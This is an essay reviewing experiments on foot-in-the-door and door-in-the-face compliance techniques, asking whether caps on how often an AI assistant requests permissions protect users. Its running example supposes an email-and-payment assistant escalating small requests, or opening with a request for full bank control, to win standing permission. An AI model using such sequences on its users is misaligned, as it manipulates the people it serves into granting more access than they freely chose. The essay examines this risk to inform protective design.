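# Sequential requests and the limits of capping how often an AI may ask

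## Requests, sequences and caps

People agree to some requests more readily because of what happened just before. A charity collector may ask for a signature and then for money. A seller may secure a customer's agreement and then raise the price. Someone who is refused may wait a week and ask again. Social psychologists have run experiments on such sequences since the 1960s. The request the asker ultimately wants granted is called the target request, and anything earlier only prepares for it.

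A cap is a rule that limits how many requests an asker may make, whether in total, per period or after a refusal. Caps are appealing for AI assistants that ask a user's permission before sending a message or spending money on the user's behalf. Software can ask someone many times a day at almost no cost to whoever runs it, and a cap is easy to write down and check. It is harder to tell whether a cap protects the person who has to answer, and that depends partly on how much a yes is worth.

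### Compliance, persuasion and consent

In *Social Influence*, a review of the psychological research, Cialdini and Goldstein (2004) define compliance as acquiescence to a request. The request can be explicit, as when someone collects donations at the door, or implied, as when a political advertisement praises a candidate without mentioning voting. Either way, the recipient knows that someone is urging a response.

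Under that definition, compliance requires only that a person does what the asker wants, unlike persuasion, which changes the person's mind. The extreme case is Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which ordinary people followed orders to give someone else what they believed were electric shocks. Cialdini and Goldstein note that the participants opposed the orders in both feeling and attitude. But orders from an authority put more pressure on people than requests do, so the experiments are a poor guide to how people respond to a polite question on a screen.

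A milder case appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which takes it from the bioethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. A physician makes clear that he will be upset if his patient does not take a drug. The patient is still not convinced that the drug is the best course, but agrees for the sake of a better relationship with the doctor. The patient could have refused, though it would have been awkward.

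Medical ethics has the most worked-out account of what counts as consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes valid consent as a yes from someone who has the capacity to decide, has enough information, and decides voluntarily. A coerced yes is not voluntary, and most philosophers define coercion roughly as a threat to make someone seriously worse off than they are or should be unless they agree. An assistant that asks the same question for the fifth time makes no such threat, so by this definition it is not coercing its user.

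But voluntariness can be in doubt even without a threat. The entry on manipulation lists continual nagging among the tactics commonly called manipulative. One family of theories explains this by the pressure nagging exerts, which makes it burdensome to keep refusing but falls short of coercion. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent, but they agree much less about which influences are manipulative. The same entry describes someone who keeps offering rational arguments to a person who has made clear that the arguments are unwelcome. This seems like too much influence, but not like manipulation. Repeated asking can therefore produce a yes of doubtful quality, but repetition alone does not settle whether the yes is valid.

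There is some direct evidence that people can agree to a request without feeling free to refuse it. Sommers and Bohns (2019), in *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, asked people in a laboratory to unlock their smartphones and hand them to an experimenter, who would search the phones in another room. In the first experiment, 100 of 103 people did so. Most people in a separate group, who only imagined the request, thought a reasonable person would refuse. Those who faced the real request also reported feeling less free to refuse than the others expected to feel.

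In a second experiment, the experimenter told participants that they could say no, but this neither significantly lowered the rate of agreement nor made people feel freer. Sommers and Bohns conclude that the pressure is social and that telling people their rights does little to relieve it. In *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance*, Sommers and Bohns (2024) found a similar gap when the experimenter asked to read through the search history on people's phones. 92% allowed it, against 27% who predicted that they would. The gap also appeared with bag searches and in a more representative sample whose members earned money for accurate predictions.

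These participants had come to a research laboratory, and some may have agreed because they trusted the researcher, which would make their agreement less worrying than it looks. The request also wasn't preceded by a sequence of others, but that is why the result matters for caps. A single request produced nearly universal agreement and a reduced sense of freedom. The result should also make anyone who designs a cap wary of their own intuition about how easy it is to say no.

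### How the experiments work

*Techniques of Social Influence* (Dolinski, 2016) describes sequential techniques as those in which a different request, harder or easier to fulfil, precedes the main one. Dolinski also explains why watching skilled practitioners cannot show that a technique works. For example, a shoe salesman pretends that he cannot find the customer's size, disappears for a few minutes and returns with "the last pair". If the customer buys the shoes, an observer cannot tell whether the pretence helped or the customer would have bought them anyway.

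An experiment separates these possibilities by randomly assigning people to receive either the whole sequence or only the target request. The control rate is the share of people who agree when they receive only the target request. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in generosity, mood, spare time and everything else, so a difference in agreement larger than chance would produce is due to the sequence.

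The choice of comparison groups matters a good deal. Cialdini and Goldstein recount an experiment in which researchers sold holiday cards door to door for three dollars. Some householders heard only the price. Others heard the price as "three hundred pennies", a remark that the cards were a bargain, or various combinations of the two. Sales rose above the control rate only when the price in pennies came first and the remark about a bargain followed. A seller who had only ever used both lines together could easily have credited the word "bargain" for the extra sales.

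Suppose a researcher makes a small request, then makes the target request only to people who agreed to the small one. These people are likely to be more agreeable than those who refused, and would have agreed to the target request more often even without the small one. A fair comparison counts everyone randomly assigned to the sequence, including those who refused the small request.

Researchers also have to choose what to count as agreement. Some record verbal agreement, such as a promise to give up an afternoon for a charity, while others record behaviour, such as whether the person turns up. The two can differ a lot, because people may agree just to end a phone call. The difference nearly disappears for software permissions. Clicking "Allow" both expresses agreement and grants the permission, usually with immediate effect, so the person can't agree and then fail to follow through. Experiments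 that measure only verbal agreement may therefore be more informative about software permissions than about charities.

### What an effect size of .15 means

Researchers usually report the strength of these techniques as a correlation, r, between receiving the technique and agreeing to the target request. An r of 0 means the technique makes no difference. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), a meta-analysis (a pooling of results from many experiments), gives r = .17 for a small request followed by a larger one and r = .15 for a large request followed by a smaller one. It calls both effects small, even under the best conditions.

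Small is hard to picture. Rosenthal (1982), in *A Simple, General Purpose Display of Magnitude of Experimental Effect*, introduced with Donald Rubin a way of turning r into two success rates. Randolph and Edmondson (2005), in *Using the Binomial Effect Size Display (BESD)*, set out the arithmetic for two groups of equal size:

- rate with the technique = 0.50 + r/2
- rate without it = 0.50 − r/2

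With r = .15, people say yes 57.5% of the time when the sequence comes first and 42.5% of the time when it doesn't, a difference of about 15 people per 100.

These are standardised percentages, not observed rates. The conversion assumes that half of all the people in the experiment agreed, and Randolph and Edmondson cite critics who argue that it becomes more misleading as the true rate moves away from half. For equal groups, the difference between the two rates is 2r × √(p(1 − p)), where p is the overall rate of agreement. When p is one half, the difference is simply r, or 15 percentage points. When only 10% of people agree overall, the same r of .15 gives a difference of 9 points, between 5.5% and 14.5%. The technique then adds fewer people but multiplies agreement by about 2.6, compared with about 1.35 when half agree overall. Anyone assessing a real request would therefore want to know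 the control rate as well as r.

It also doesn't identify the additional people. Of the 57 or 58 who agree after the sequence, about 42 would probably have agreed without it, and the data don't show which ones. The 15 points are also a net figure, since a sequence may put off a few people while winning over more. A person who agreed because of the sequence has not necessarily given bad consent, since an earlier request might have made them think about the matter properly for the first time.

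*Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* argues that even an r of .05, which is very small for explaining a single event, can have consequences over a fairly short run of events. Effects can also add up across many users. If the order of questions raised agreement by 15 percentage points, an assistant with a million users would get permission from 150,000 more people. The effect comes from experiments with human askers, however, and may not carry over to software.

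### Four kinds of cap

User fatigue already gives designers a reason to make AI assistants ask less often, and this reason has little to do with sequences of requests. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes minimising consent requests as one practical direction, but leaves open where the threshold for asking should lie. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites earlier research suggesting that additional prompts may work less well as safety controls when people tire of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews with software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver work, which would make them poor evidence of what users prefer.

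A simple cap can take four forms.

| Cap | Rule | When the asker may ask again |
|---|---|---|
| Number per period | At most a fixed number of requests in each day, week or month | When the next period begins |
| Lockout after refusal | No repeat of a refused request for a fixed time | When the lockout ends; different requests may go ahead meanwhile |
| Waiting period | A minimum time between one request and the next, whatever the answer | When that time has passed |
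| Lifetime limit | At most a fixed number of requests, ever | Never, after the last one |

A weekly limit lets an asker use the whole allowance within a minute, which a waiting period prevents. Of the four forms, only a lockout depends on the answer. Medical ethics offers some support for treating a refusal as special. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consent, a patient's refusal of an intervention in their body often stands even when they lack the information or capacity to give valid consent. Permission to send email is a much smaller matter than surgery, but the idea carries over reasonably well. A user should not have to justify a refusal for it to count.

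All four rules also need a definition of a request, and a lockout needs a test for when two requests are the same. This problem already arises in practice. One user interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several permission requests, and the assistant then carried on with a different approach. The user could not tell whether it still respected the boundary the refusals were meant to set.

### Two claims and a running example

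A cap controls only the number and timing of requests, so it can prevent pressure only if the pressure comes from one of those. The phone experiments count against the unqualified claim that a cap prevents pressure, since a single request was enough. The narrower claim that a cap removes whatever pressure repetition adds is more plausible, but it needs evidence that repetition does add pressure and that spacing or limiting the requests removes it.

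A sceptic makes the opposite claim, that escalating small requests get around any simple cap. The asker starts with a minor request and moves up in steps that each stay within the limit. This assumes that agreeing to small requests makes people more likely to agree to larger ones, and that every step fits under the cap. Either assumption could be false. One simple cap that reliably stopped the escalation would also refute the claim.

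An example makes both claims easier to judge. An AI assistant drafts a user's emails and prepares payments, and the user has so far approved each one separately. The target request is for standing permission to send email and make payments without asking. The assistant may make three requests a week for new permissions, and it may not repeat a refused request for 14 days. Routine questions about whether to send a particular draft do not count towards the three. The assistant therefore has a cap on requests per period and a lockout after refusal, but no waiting period or lifetime limit.

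An assistant that requests standing permission is asking a lot, because the user must agree to actions before knowing their details. Bioethicists usually disapprove of the medical equivalent, in which a patient gives general consent to whatever the physician thinks appropriate, though they find it easier to accept when the patient can take back control at any time. Standing permission also has an appeal unrelated to trust in the assistant, because it stops the questions. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of how people authorise AI tools, included a screening question on how often participants chose "Always Allow" simply to get rid of the prompt.

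## A small request first: foot-in-the-door

In arguing against caps, the sceptic assumes that someone who has agreed to something small is readier to agree to something larger. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique. There is fairly good evidence that it works, but the average effect is much smaller than the two most famous experiments suggest, and nobody has settled why it happens.

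### The two experiments of 1966

Freedman and Fraser named the technique in *Compliance without pressure* (1966). In their first experiment, they telephoned housewives with a large request, to let a team of men into their homes for two hours to list and classify all their household products. They divided the women into four groups of 36. One group heard only this request. The other three had received a call a few days earlier, and the content of that call varied.

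| Earlier call | Agreed to the inventory |
|---|---|
| Caller asked the woman to answer some questions about soap, and put the questions to her if she agreed | 52.8% |
| Caller asked her to answer the questions, but said they would come another time | 33.3% |
| Caller told her about the organisation and asked for nothing | 27.8% |
| No earlier call | 22.2% |

The study includes the two middle groups because an earlier call not only obtains a small yes but also makes the caller familiar, and people may prefer to let in men from an organisation they have heard of. Familiarity seems to have had little effect, since the difference between 27.8% and 22.2% is only two women. Nine more women agreed in the group that got the soap questions than in the group that had merely heard of the organisation, and that gap is harder to attribute to chance.

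It is less clear that people have to carry out the small request for the technique to work. Seven more women agreed to the larger request after answering the questions than after only agreeing to answer them, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

About a third of the women refused the small request, and none of them later agreed to the large one. Freedman and Fraser rightly included them in the 52.8%. Excluding them would have raised the rate to roughly 79%. People who use the technique for a living see a rate close to 79%, because they rarely make the large request to anyone who refused the small one. This is a good reason to distrust their estimates of how well the technique works.

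The second experiment changed the person asking. The large request was now to put a big, ugly sign in the front yard urging motorists to drive carefully. Among householders who heard only that request, 16.7% agreed. Two weeks earlier, a different person had asked the other four groups for a small favour, which was either to display a small sign or to sign a petition. The subject was either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Dolinski reproduces the rates of agreement to the big sign, from groups of 19 to 25 people:

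| Subject of the small request | Display a small sign | Sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Safe driving | 76.0% | 47.8% |
| Keeping California beautiful | 47.6% | 47.4% |

Agreement was highest when the small request matched the large one in both subject and kind of act. But people who had signed a petition about the beauty of California, which had nothing to do with road safety, were still nearly three times as likely to accept the sign as people who had signed nothing.

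The second asker behaved as though he had no connection with the first, so the extra agreement can't have come from liking the first asker or from the awkwardness of turning down someone the householder had already helped. The effect of the small request lasted two weeks and carried over to a stranger's request. This is a problem for caps that count each asker's requests separately, because they would treat the big sign as a first request. The email assistant's weekly cap, for example, doesn't count permissions that the user recently gave to another app.

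Both experiments found large effects. Converted to the correlation r, the effect in the first was about .32 when comparing people asked the soap questions with people who got no earlier call. In the second, the effect was about .59 in the most effective condition. Later research has found much smaller effects on average.

### Why a small yes might lead to a larger one

Freedman and Fraser suggested that agreeing to a small request changes how people see themselves. A person who signs a petition starts to see themselves as someone who supports good causes and says yes to strangers, and then acts that way when the next stranger asks for something.

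The psychologist Daryl Bem later worked out the general idea as self-perception theory, which holds that people infer their own attitudes partly from their behaviour, much as they infer other people's. Dolinski gives the example of a woman who concludes that she likes soap operas because she watches them every day. She can infer this only if nothing else explains her behaviour better. If a research company pays her to watch, or her television receives only one channel, she learns little about her tastes from watching.

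The theory therefore predicts that paying people for the small act should remove the effect. Miron Zuckerman, Michele Lazzaro and Diane Waldgeir tested this in 1979. They phoned people and asked for a five-minute interview about pedestrian safety, offering half of them $1.50. Two days later, another caller asked for a 25-minute interview about household products. Among people who received only the second request, 45% agreed, compared with 64.3% of those who had received the first request without payment and 33.3% of those who had been offered the money.

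Seymour Uranowitz got a similar pattern in 1975 without using money. He asked women in supermarkets to watch his shopping bag while he looked for something he said he had lost, either his wallet or a dollar bill. Almost anyone would help a man who has lost his wallet, so helping him reveals little about the helper. A lost dollar is a weaker reason to help. Afterwards another experimenter dropped a parcel from a bag nearby. Of the women who had helped over the dollar, 80% told the experimenter about the parcel, compared with 45% of those who had helped over the wallet and 35% of those who hadn't been asked for help. Nobody asked the women to mention the parcel, so the small favour seems to have made them more helpful in general, not just more obedient.

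There is also some evidence from children. Nancy Eisenberg and colleagues (1987) reasoned that children under seven cannot yet infer their own character from their actions, so the technique should fail with them. They asked children to give up one of six toy coupons for poor children. A day or two later, they let the children choose between playing with toys and sorting coloured paper for children in hospital. The earlier request made no difference at ages five and six, a difference close to statistical significance at seven and eight, and a clear difference at ten and eleven.

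The most damaging result for the self-perception explanation comes from an experiment that measured both self-image and agreement in the same people. Donald Gorassini and James Olson (1995) asked participants for five to ten minutes of help, had them rate how altruistic they were, and then asked them to take part in a long experiment. As the theory predicts, people who had helped rated themselves as more altruistic than a control group did, and they agreed to the long experiment more often. But Dolinski reports that those who had come to see themselves as altruists were no more likely than the control group to agree. The extra agreement came from people whose view of themselves had not changed.

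An earlier experiment by James Dillard had looked more favourable. People who had addressed envelopes for an environmental organisation later expressed more positive attitudes to protecting the environment and were more willing to spend several hours building a hiking trail. But Dillard measured attitudes in some people and willingness in others, so he could not have detected the mismatch that Gorassini and Olson found.

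A simpler explanation is that people may dislike acting inconsistently with what they did before, whether or not they have formed a new view of themselves. Eisenberg's results fit this equally well, since a child who doesn't connect today's choice with yesterday's has nothing to be consistent with. Robert Cialdini, Melanie Trost and Jason Newsom (1995) developed a questionnaire to measure how much people value consistency and found that high scorers were more susceptible to the technique. The California petition is harder to explain this way. People who signed it could have refused a road-safety sign without being inconsistent, unless they were trying to be consistent with something as broad as "I help with public causes". In that case, the consistency explanation is hard to distinguish from self-perception.

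A related explanation is commitment, the idea that the small act gives people a stake in the cause or in the course of action they have begun. This suggests that a bigger first step should work better, but the results are mixed. Clive Seligman and colleagues asked people to answer 5, 20, 30 or 45 survey questions before asking them to answer 55, and only the two longer surveys increased agreement. In a study of organ donation by Bernardo Carducci and colleagues, a 5-item questionnaire worked about as well as a 20-item one. Dolinski's own street experiment suggests that even a very small first step may be enough. A man asked passers-by for directions to a street that did not exist, so the most they could do was think for a moment and apologise. A hundred metres further on, a woman asked them to watch her heavy bag while she visited a friend. Of these people, 58% agreed, compared with 34% of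 those who had not been asked for directions.

The first request may also remove a reason for refusing the second. People often turn strangers down because they expect trouble, and a small favour that goes pleasantly makes trouble seem less likely. Robert Rittle (1981) arranged for some participants to meet a child struggling with a vending machine. Those who helped did not rate themselves as significantly more altruistic afterwards, but they were less inclined to believe that helping a stranger leads to problems. However, most of them had helped before anyone asked, so the experiment may not have tested foot-in-the-door.

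Reactance, the resistance people feel when they sense pressure on their freedom to choose, can make them less likely to agree to a second request. Someone who has just done a favour may think the asker is taking advantage of them and refuse a request they would otherwise have accepted. Jerry Burger argued in his 1999 review of the technique that several processes operate at once, some raising agreement and others, such as reactance, lowering it. That would explain why similar-looking experiments get different results, but it also makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any outcome fits some mixture of processes.

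The email assistant's user has an obvious outside reason to grant small permissions, since the assistant saves time. If self-perception drives the foot-in-the-door effect, this convenience should weaken it, as the $1.50 did. If the effect comes from losing reasons to refuse, convenience could strengthen it, because each permission that causes no trouble removes a worry about the next one.

The second possibility is also less troubling. A user who has watched the assistant send fifty harmless emails has learned something about whether to trust it with email, but much less about whether to trust it with payments. If the assistant then asks for standing permission to do both, it encourages the user to treat its record with email as evidence that it can be trusted with payments.

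### How large the effect is, and when it appears

In *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), Dillard and colleagues reported an average of r = .17, a little over half the effect in the soap experiment. A practitioner who ignores the conditions that favour the technique should expect less.

Arthur Beaman and colleagues had pooled 120 experimental groups the year before. They included conference papers and unpublished manuscripts, which partly offsets journals' preference for positive results. In 1986, Edward Fern, Kent Monroe and Ramon Avila reviewed 59 articles on foot-in-the-door and door-in-the-face. In 2005, Alexandre Pascual and Nicolas Guéguen compared the two techniques using only studies that had tried both, and found them about equally effective.

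These reviews agree that paying people for the first act weakens or eliminates the technique's effect, but they agree much less about the first act itself. According to Howe's (1993) summary in *Voluntary Consent to Police Searches*, Beaman's group and Fern's group found that carrying out the small request works better than only agreeing to it, while Dillard's group did not. Fern's group found that a moderate first request works best, but the other two found no benefit from a larger one.

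Dillard and colleagues concluded from this that self-perception theory was seriously flawed. According to the theory, more effort should give people stronger evidence about what sort of person they are, and so make them more likely to agree, but the extra effort did not raise agreement. The payment results still support the theory, though, and no other explanation on the list predicts them so directly.

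The topic of the request may matter most for AI assistants. Dillard and colleagues report that the technique requires a prosocial topic, meaning one that benefits other people or a public cause. Fern's group found a difference of degree: people agreed more to prosocial requests than to self-interested ones. Few permission prompts have a prosocial topic. An assistant that requests permission to make payments without asking first offers its user convenience, and its developer probably gains from the extra use. If the technique does require a prosocial topic, it will help the sceptic's escalating assistant much less than it would help the Red Cross.

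But I would not lean heavily on that limit.

The household inventory and the interview about household products were both for a consumer organisation and helped nobody in obvious need. In a 1986 study by Michael Patch, the asker first requested permission to send a 50-question survey about television, then made the target request, which was to keep a diary of viewing habits. The sequence raised agreement whether the asker claimed to represent a non-profit parents' group or a commercial consulting firm. So the technique can work for dull or commercial causes, although it probably works better for good ones.

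The evidence on similarity is thinner. In the lawn-sign experiment, a small first request that closely matched the larger one raised compliance by about 28 percentage points more than an unrelated first request did, but the groups compared had only around twenty people each. If this difference holds, an assistant that wants standing permission for email would be more likely to get it by first asking for a smaller email permission than for an unrelated one, such as access to the calendar. A well-designed assistant would ask for the smaller email permission first anyway, so the order alone is no sign that anyone is trying to manipulate the user.

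A limited search in October 2026 found no direct replication (a repeat that follows the original procedure as closely as possible) of either 1966 experiment. The original door-in-the-face study has at least one, reported by Genschow, Westfal and colleagues in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?* FORRT's *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records it as successful.

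The nearest equivalent for foot-in-the-door may be a 1973 experiment by Robert Baron, which Howe describes. The target request was again a large lawn sign, this time against pollution, and a different person made it a week after the first request. The technique worked only when the people asking were men and the first request was very small, to accept a leaflet. Householders first asked to sign a petition, find two more signatures and post it back were not significantly more likely than the control group to accept the sign. The many other experiments support the general idea, but they are no reason to expect 76% agreement if someone ran the 1966 study again.

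### Blood donors who were not persuaded

Most of the early successes involved target requests that were easy to grant, such as answering a survey or giving a small sum to charity. In *Blood Donation and the Foot-in-the-Door Technique*, Foss and Dempsey (1979) tested the technique on giving blood, which people are more reluctant to do. They ran three experiments with students living in university dormitories shortly before a mobile blood-collection unit came to campus.

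In the first, a volunteer asked students to put a poster about the visit on their door. The request to give blood followed immediately, three days later or five days later. Of the students who were asked to put up the poster, 54% agreed to give blood, compared with 53% of those who were not. Only about half of the students who agreed turned up, or 26% of each group.

Foss and Dempsey then considered whether the poster had been too trivial to change anyone's view of themselves. In the second experiment, they telephoned students and asked some to answer a few questions, some to display the poster and some to recruit four friends as donors. Overall, 26% of these students later agreed to give blood, compared with 20% of the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only four of the 135 students gave blood, too few to compare the groups.

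The third experiment made the same small requests in person. Of the students who had received the poster request, 31% came to give blood, compared with 6% of the control group. But the poster group happened to include more previous donors, 47% against 37%, and previous donors were three times as likely to donate. Foss and Dempsey therefore attributed the result to the makeup of the group. This seems reasonable, since it was the only positive result among eighteen comparisons.

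They concluded that the technique does not work with blood donation, which is a stronger claim than their data support. In the three experiments combined, about 38% of the students who had received a first request agreed to give blood, against 32% of those who had not. With samples of this size, the margin of error on that difference is roughly 12 points either way. An average foot-in-the-door effect would produce a gap of about 16 points here, so the results are compatible with no effect and, just barely, with an average one.

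Foss and Dempsey, who were interested in practical use, anticipated part of this objection. They argued that a small effect would not justify contacting everyone twice. If 12% of people donate when simply asked, raising that by a quarter adds only three donors per hundred. This argument is sensible for a blood service that relies on volunteers knocking on doors, but not for software, where a second request takes almost no effort and three more users per hundred could be well worth having.

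They also complained that textbooks had overstated the technique because journals discouraged reports of negative results. Cialdini and Karen Ascani had already failed to recruit blood donors with the technique in 1976.

However, whether the technique works may not depend only on how much the second request demands. In another study by Carducci, people who completed a questionnaire about organ donation were more willing two weeks later to become donors. Agreeing to donate organs someday is easier than giving blood tomorrow. Giving an assistant standing permission is similar to agreeing to donate organs, because it takes one click and any harm comes later, if at all.

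### Consent to a police search

Howe's own experiment is directly about permission, and it shows how a high rate of agreement can mislead. Eighty male students came to a laboratory for what they believed was a study of physical exertion. While each student filled in a form alone, a real campus police officer walked in and showed a badge. The officer asked to see the student's identity card or to search his bag, either straight away or after a short conversation. Then the officer asked him to stand for a pat-down. The experiment stopped as soon as the student answered, and nobody was searched.

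Seventy-six of the 80 students agreed to the pat-down, and 53 complied without asking why. Fifty-seven knew they could refuse, so ignorance of the law does not explain the result. In an earlier study by Howe, half of the students who only imagined an officer asking to look in their bag said they would refuse, but in the laboratory every student whom the officer asked to open his bag agreed.

No student received the pat-down request on its own, so there is no control rate, and the high rate of agreement does not support the technique, although Howe suggests that it gives some support. Howe left that condition out on the grounds that real officers seldom begin with a pat-down. The comparisons that the experiment did include found nothing in the technique's favour. Agreement was no higher after the bag search than after the identity check. All four students who refused had first had the friendly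 conversation, though four people are too few to show that the conversation backfired.

Because 95% of students agreed, one version of the sequence could also hardly have done better than another. Nearly everyone in Sommers and Bohns's first phone experiment agreed without a smaller request beforehand, and the officers may not have needed to ask for the identity card or the bag search first either.

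## A large request first: door-in-the-face

In the door-in-the-face technique, the asker makes a large request, expecting a refusal, and then makes the smaller target request. The email assistant could ask for full control of its user's bank account and, when the user declines, ask for standing permission to send email and make payments. That would use only two of its three weekly requests. On average the technique works about as well as foot-in-the-door, but its success depends much more on who makes the second request, and with some requests it backfires.

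### Two hours at the zoo

Robert Cialdini and five colleagues published the first door-in-the-face experiments in 1975. In the first one, as Dolinski describes it, a researcher claimed to work for an institution that helped juvenile offenders and asked people to accompany a group of the offenders on a two-hour trip to the zoo. Of the people who heard only this request, 16.7% agreed. The researcher first asked others to counsel young offenders for two hours a week over two years. After they refused, 50% agreed to the zoo trip.

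A third group heard both requests at once and could choose either one. Nobody chose the two years, and 25% chose the zoo. This group could also compare the trip with the larger request, so if the comparison alone made two hours sound reasonable, far more of them should have agreed.

The difference between 50% and 16.7% corresponds to an r of about .35, more than twice the average that later researchers found.

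In the second experiment, Cialdini's team had one person make the large request and a different person make the smaller one for some participants. Miller, Seligman and colleagues (1976) report in *Perceptual contrast versus reciprocal concession as mediators of induced compliance* that the sequence did not work in this form.

Snyder and Cunningham got a similar result with surveys in *To comply or not comply* (1975). The second request, to answer 30 questions, came from a different organisation. About 33% of people who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 22% of those who had first received a large request and 52% of those who had first received a small one. Agreeing to a small request made people more willing to help a different asker, as with the California lawn signs, while refusing a large one seems to have made them less willing. An asker who wants to benefit from a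 refusal therefore has to make both requests, so a cap on each asker's requests misses fewer door-in-the-face sequences than foot-in-the-door ones.

### The replication in Cologne

Genschow and colleagues repeated the third of the 1975 experiments, which used the same two requests. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Genschow writes that researchers checking published findings had mostly picked recent ones, perhaps because the older studies relied on trained assistants and took a lot of work. His assistants asked 410 people on the University of Cologne campus the same questions that Cialdini's assistants had asked 72 students at Arizona State University 45 years earlier.

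In Cologne, 51.3% of people agreed to the zoo trip after refusing the two-year post, compared with 37.9% of those who heard only about the trip. The original rates were 54.1% and 33.3%. A further group, which first heard another request as large as the trip, agreed no more often than those who heard about the trip alone. These rates come from Hypothes.is' *27 Matching Annotations* (2021), where a reader copied them from the article.

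Genschow's team fairly describes the rates as similarly high, but the technique added less than it had in Arizona. It raised compliance by 13 percentage points in Cologne, with a margin of error of roughly 12 points either way, compared with about 21 in Arizona. Chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as Cologne's about three times in a hundred. Expressed as a correlation, the Cologne effect was about .13, close to what one would expect from the meta-analyses. All the participants were students and about three quarters were women, so the replication extends the finding to another country and generation more than to other kinds of people.

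The researchers left out anyone who agreed to the two-year post. This probably makes the technique look weaker than it is, because it removes the most willing people from the group that heard the large request first but not from the control group.

Genschow and colleagues conclude that their results support reciprocity, meaning that people answer the asker's concession with one of their own. But the results fit equally well with the idea that people agree because the trip looks small by comparison. The group that heard two equal requests makes it unlikely that asking twice explains the effect by itself. However, an equal second request is neither a concession nor smaller than the first, so this group cannot separate the two explanations. Offering a choice between both requests, or having a different person make the second one, would have tested reciprocity more sharply, but the Cologne experiment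 did neither.

### Saying yes and doing it

*Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* reports an average of r = .15 when the second request soon follows the first and the topic is prosocial. The requirement of a prosocial topic may be too strict. Dolinski cites an experiment by Claus Ebster and Barbara Neumayr (2008) in which the technique helped to sell home-made cheese.

*The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (Feeley, Anker and Aloe, 2012) reports separate effects for verbal agreement and behaviour. The effect on verbal agreement was r = .126 across 78 comparisons. The effect on behaviour was r = .052 across 39 comparisons, too small to distinguish from no effect.

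The most recent estimates are a little higher. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025), from the University at Buffalo, gives r = .14 for verbal agreement over 89 comparisons and r = .08 for behaviour over 53, both statistically significant. If half of all participants agreed, that would mean about 14 more people per hundred agreeing and 8 more carrying out the request. The verbal effect has stayed about the same over the decades, while the behavioural effect has grown.

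Both reviews also found a larger effect on verbal agreement where the control group's rate of agreement was low. The technique is most useful for requests that people would usually turn down, and it can add little to a permission that nearly everybody already grants.

For software, the verbal figure is probably the better guide, because a click on "Allow" usually takes effect at once. A person can break a promise to a charity by doing nothing, but a permission stays in place until the user remembers it and finds the setting. This is an inference from how permissions work, not a measured result. A donation made on the spot counts as behaviour and also leaves no time for second thoughts, so delay may not explain the whole gap between .14 and .08. The 2025 review found a larger behavioural effect for requests for money than for requests to volunteer, which fits the inference, at least if more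 of the donors paid at once.

The sequence can produce promises that people keep. Miller and colleagues telephoned students about volunteering at a mental health agency and asked those who agreed to make an appointment with the programme's co-ordinator. Of the 13 students who made an appointment after refusing a larger request, 11 turned up, compared with three of the six who made one in the control group.

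People sometimes accept the large request. Two of the 19 students whom Miller and colleagues asked to volunteer for two years said yes, and the researchers dropped them from the analysis. Sommers and Bohns's phone experiments also suggest that an asker who counts on a refusal may not get one. If an assistant asked for full control of a bank account and the user agreed, the assistant would have that control. The user would then have granted more than the target request, and the assistant would have asked only once.

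### Concession, contrast, guilt and appearances

Cialdini's team favoured reciprocity as the explanation, the norm that people should return what others give them. When the asker drops the large request, the other person sees a concession and feels obliged to make one too, which they can do only by agreeing to the smaller request. This accounts well for the failure with a second asker, who has given nothing up. It also accounts for the result in the group that could choose between the two requests, because the asker had made no concession.

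But Miller and colleagues noticed that when an asker retreats to a smaller request, the asker settles for less and the other person also has less to do. They tried to separate these two changes in their telephone experiment with 77 students. One group heard a request for two years' work, followed by a request for a single two-hour session. Two other groups heard about a pair of two-hour tasks. The caller described the second task to one of these groups as easier for the student, and to the other as less advantageous to himself.

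| What the student heard | Agreed by phone | Kept the appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Two years' work, then two hours | 76.5% | 64.7% |
| Two hours, then two hours of something easier | 78.9% | 57.9% |
| Two hours, then two hours less advantageous to the caller | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Two hours only | 28.6% | 14.3% |

A less demanding second request worked as well as the full sequence even when it involved no concession, while a concession that made the request no less demanding did not differ significantly from the control group. Miller and colleagues therefore preferred to explain the effect by contrast, with people judging a request against the one before it. Dolinski tells of a colleague whose estate agent priced his flat very high, then took a viewer on to a cheaper and better one, which she bought on the spot.

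The case for contrast is weaker than the table suggests. Only one group learned that the task was easier, and people may agree more readily to a task described as easy, whatever came before it. The concession was also peculiar, because a caller who says that a task matters less to him gives people less reason to help. And the researchers excluded four students from each of the two middle groups for agreeing to the first task, which was no bigger than the one the control group heard about. Those students would probably have agreed to the second task too, and counting them as agreeing would raise agreement in the concession group from 40% to 50%.

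A contrast account must also explain why offering people a choice between the two requests had so little effect in 1975. Miller and colleagues replied that people may need to consider the large request by itself and refuse it before it becomes a firm point of comparison, and that the smaller request then comes as a relief. They added that people have no reason to compare requests from unrelated askers. This is plausible, but it makes the predictions of contrast so similar to those of reciprocity that the original experiments can no longer be used to decide between them.

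Both explanations suggest that a bigger drop from the first request to the second should work better. Two earlier reviews, by Fern's group in 1986 and by Daniel O'Keefe and Scott Hale in 1998, found no such pattern, but Feeley, Fico and colleagues found one in *Is the Door-in-the-Face a Concession?*. In three sets of 25, 12 and 9 comparisons, the size of the concession correlated with the size of the effect at .35, .55 and .68. But these correlations are across different experiments, and those with bigger concessions may also have differed in other ways.

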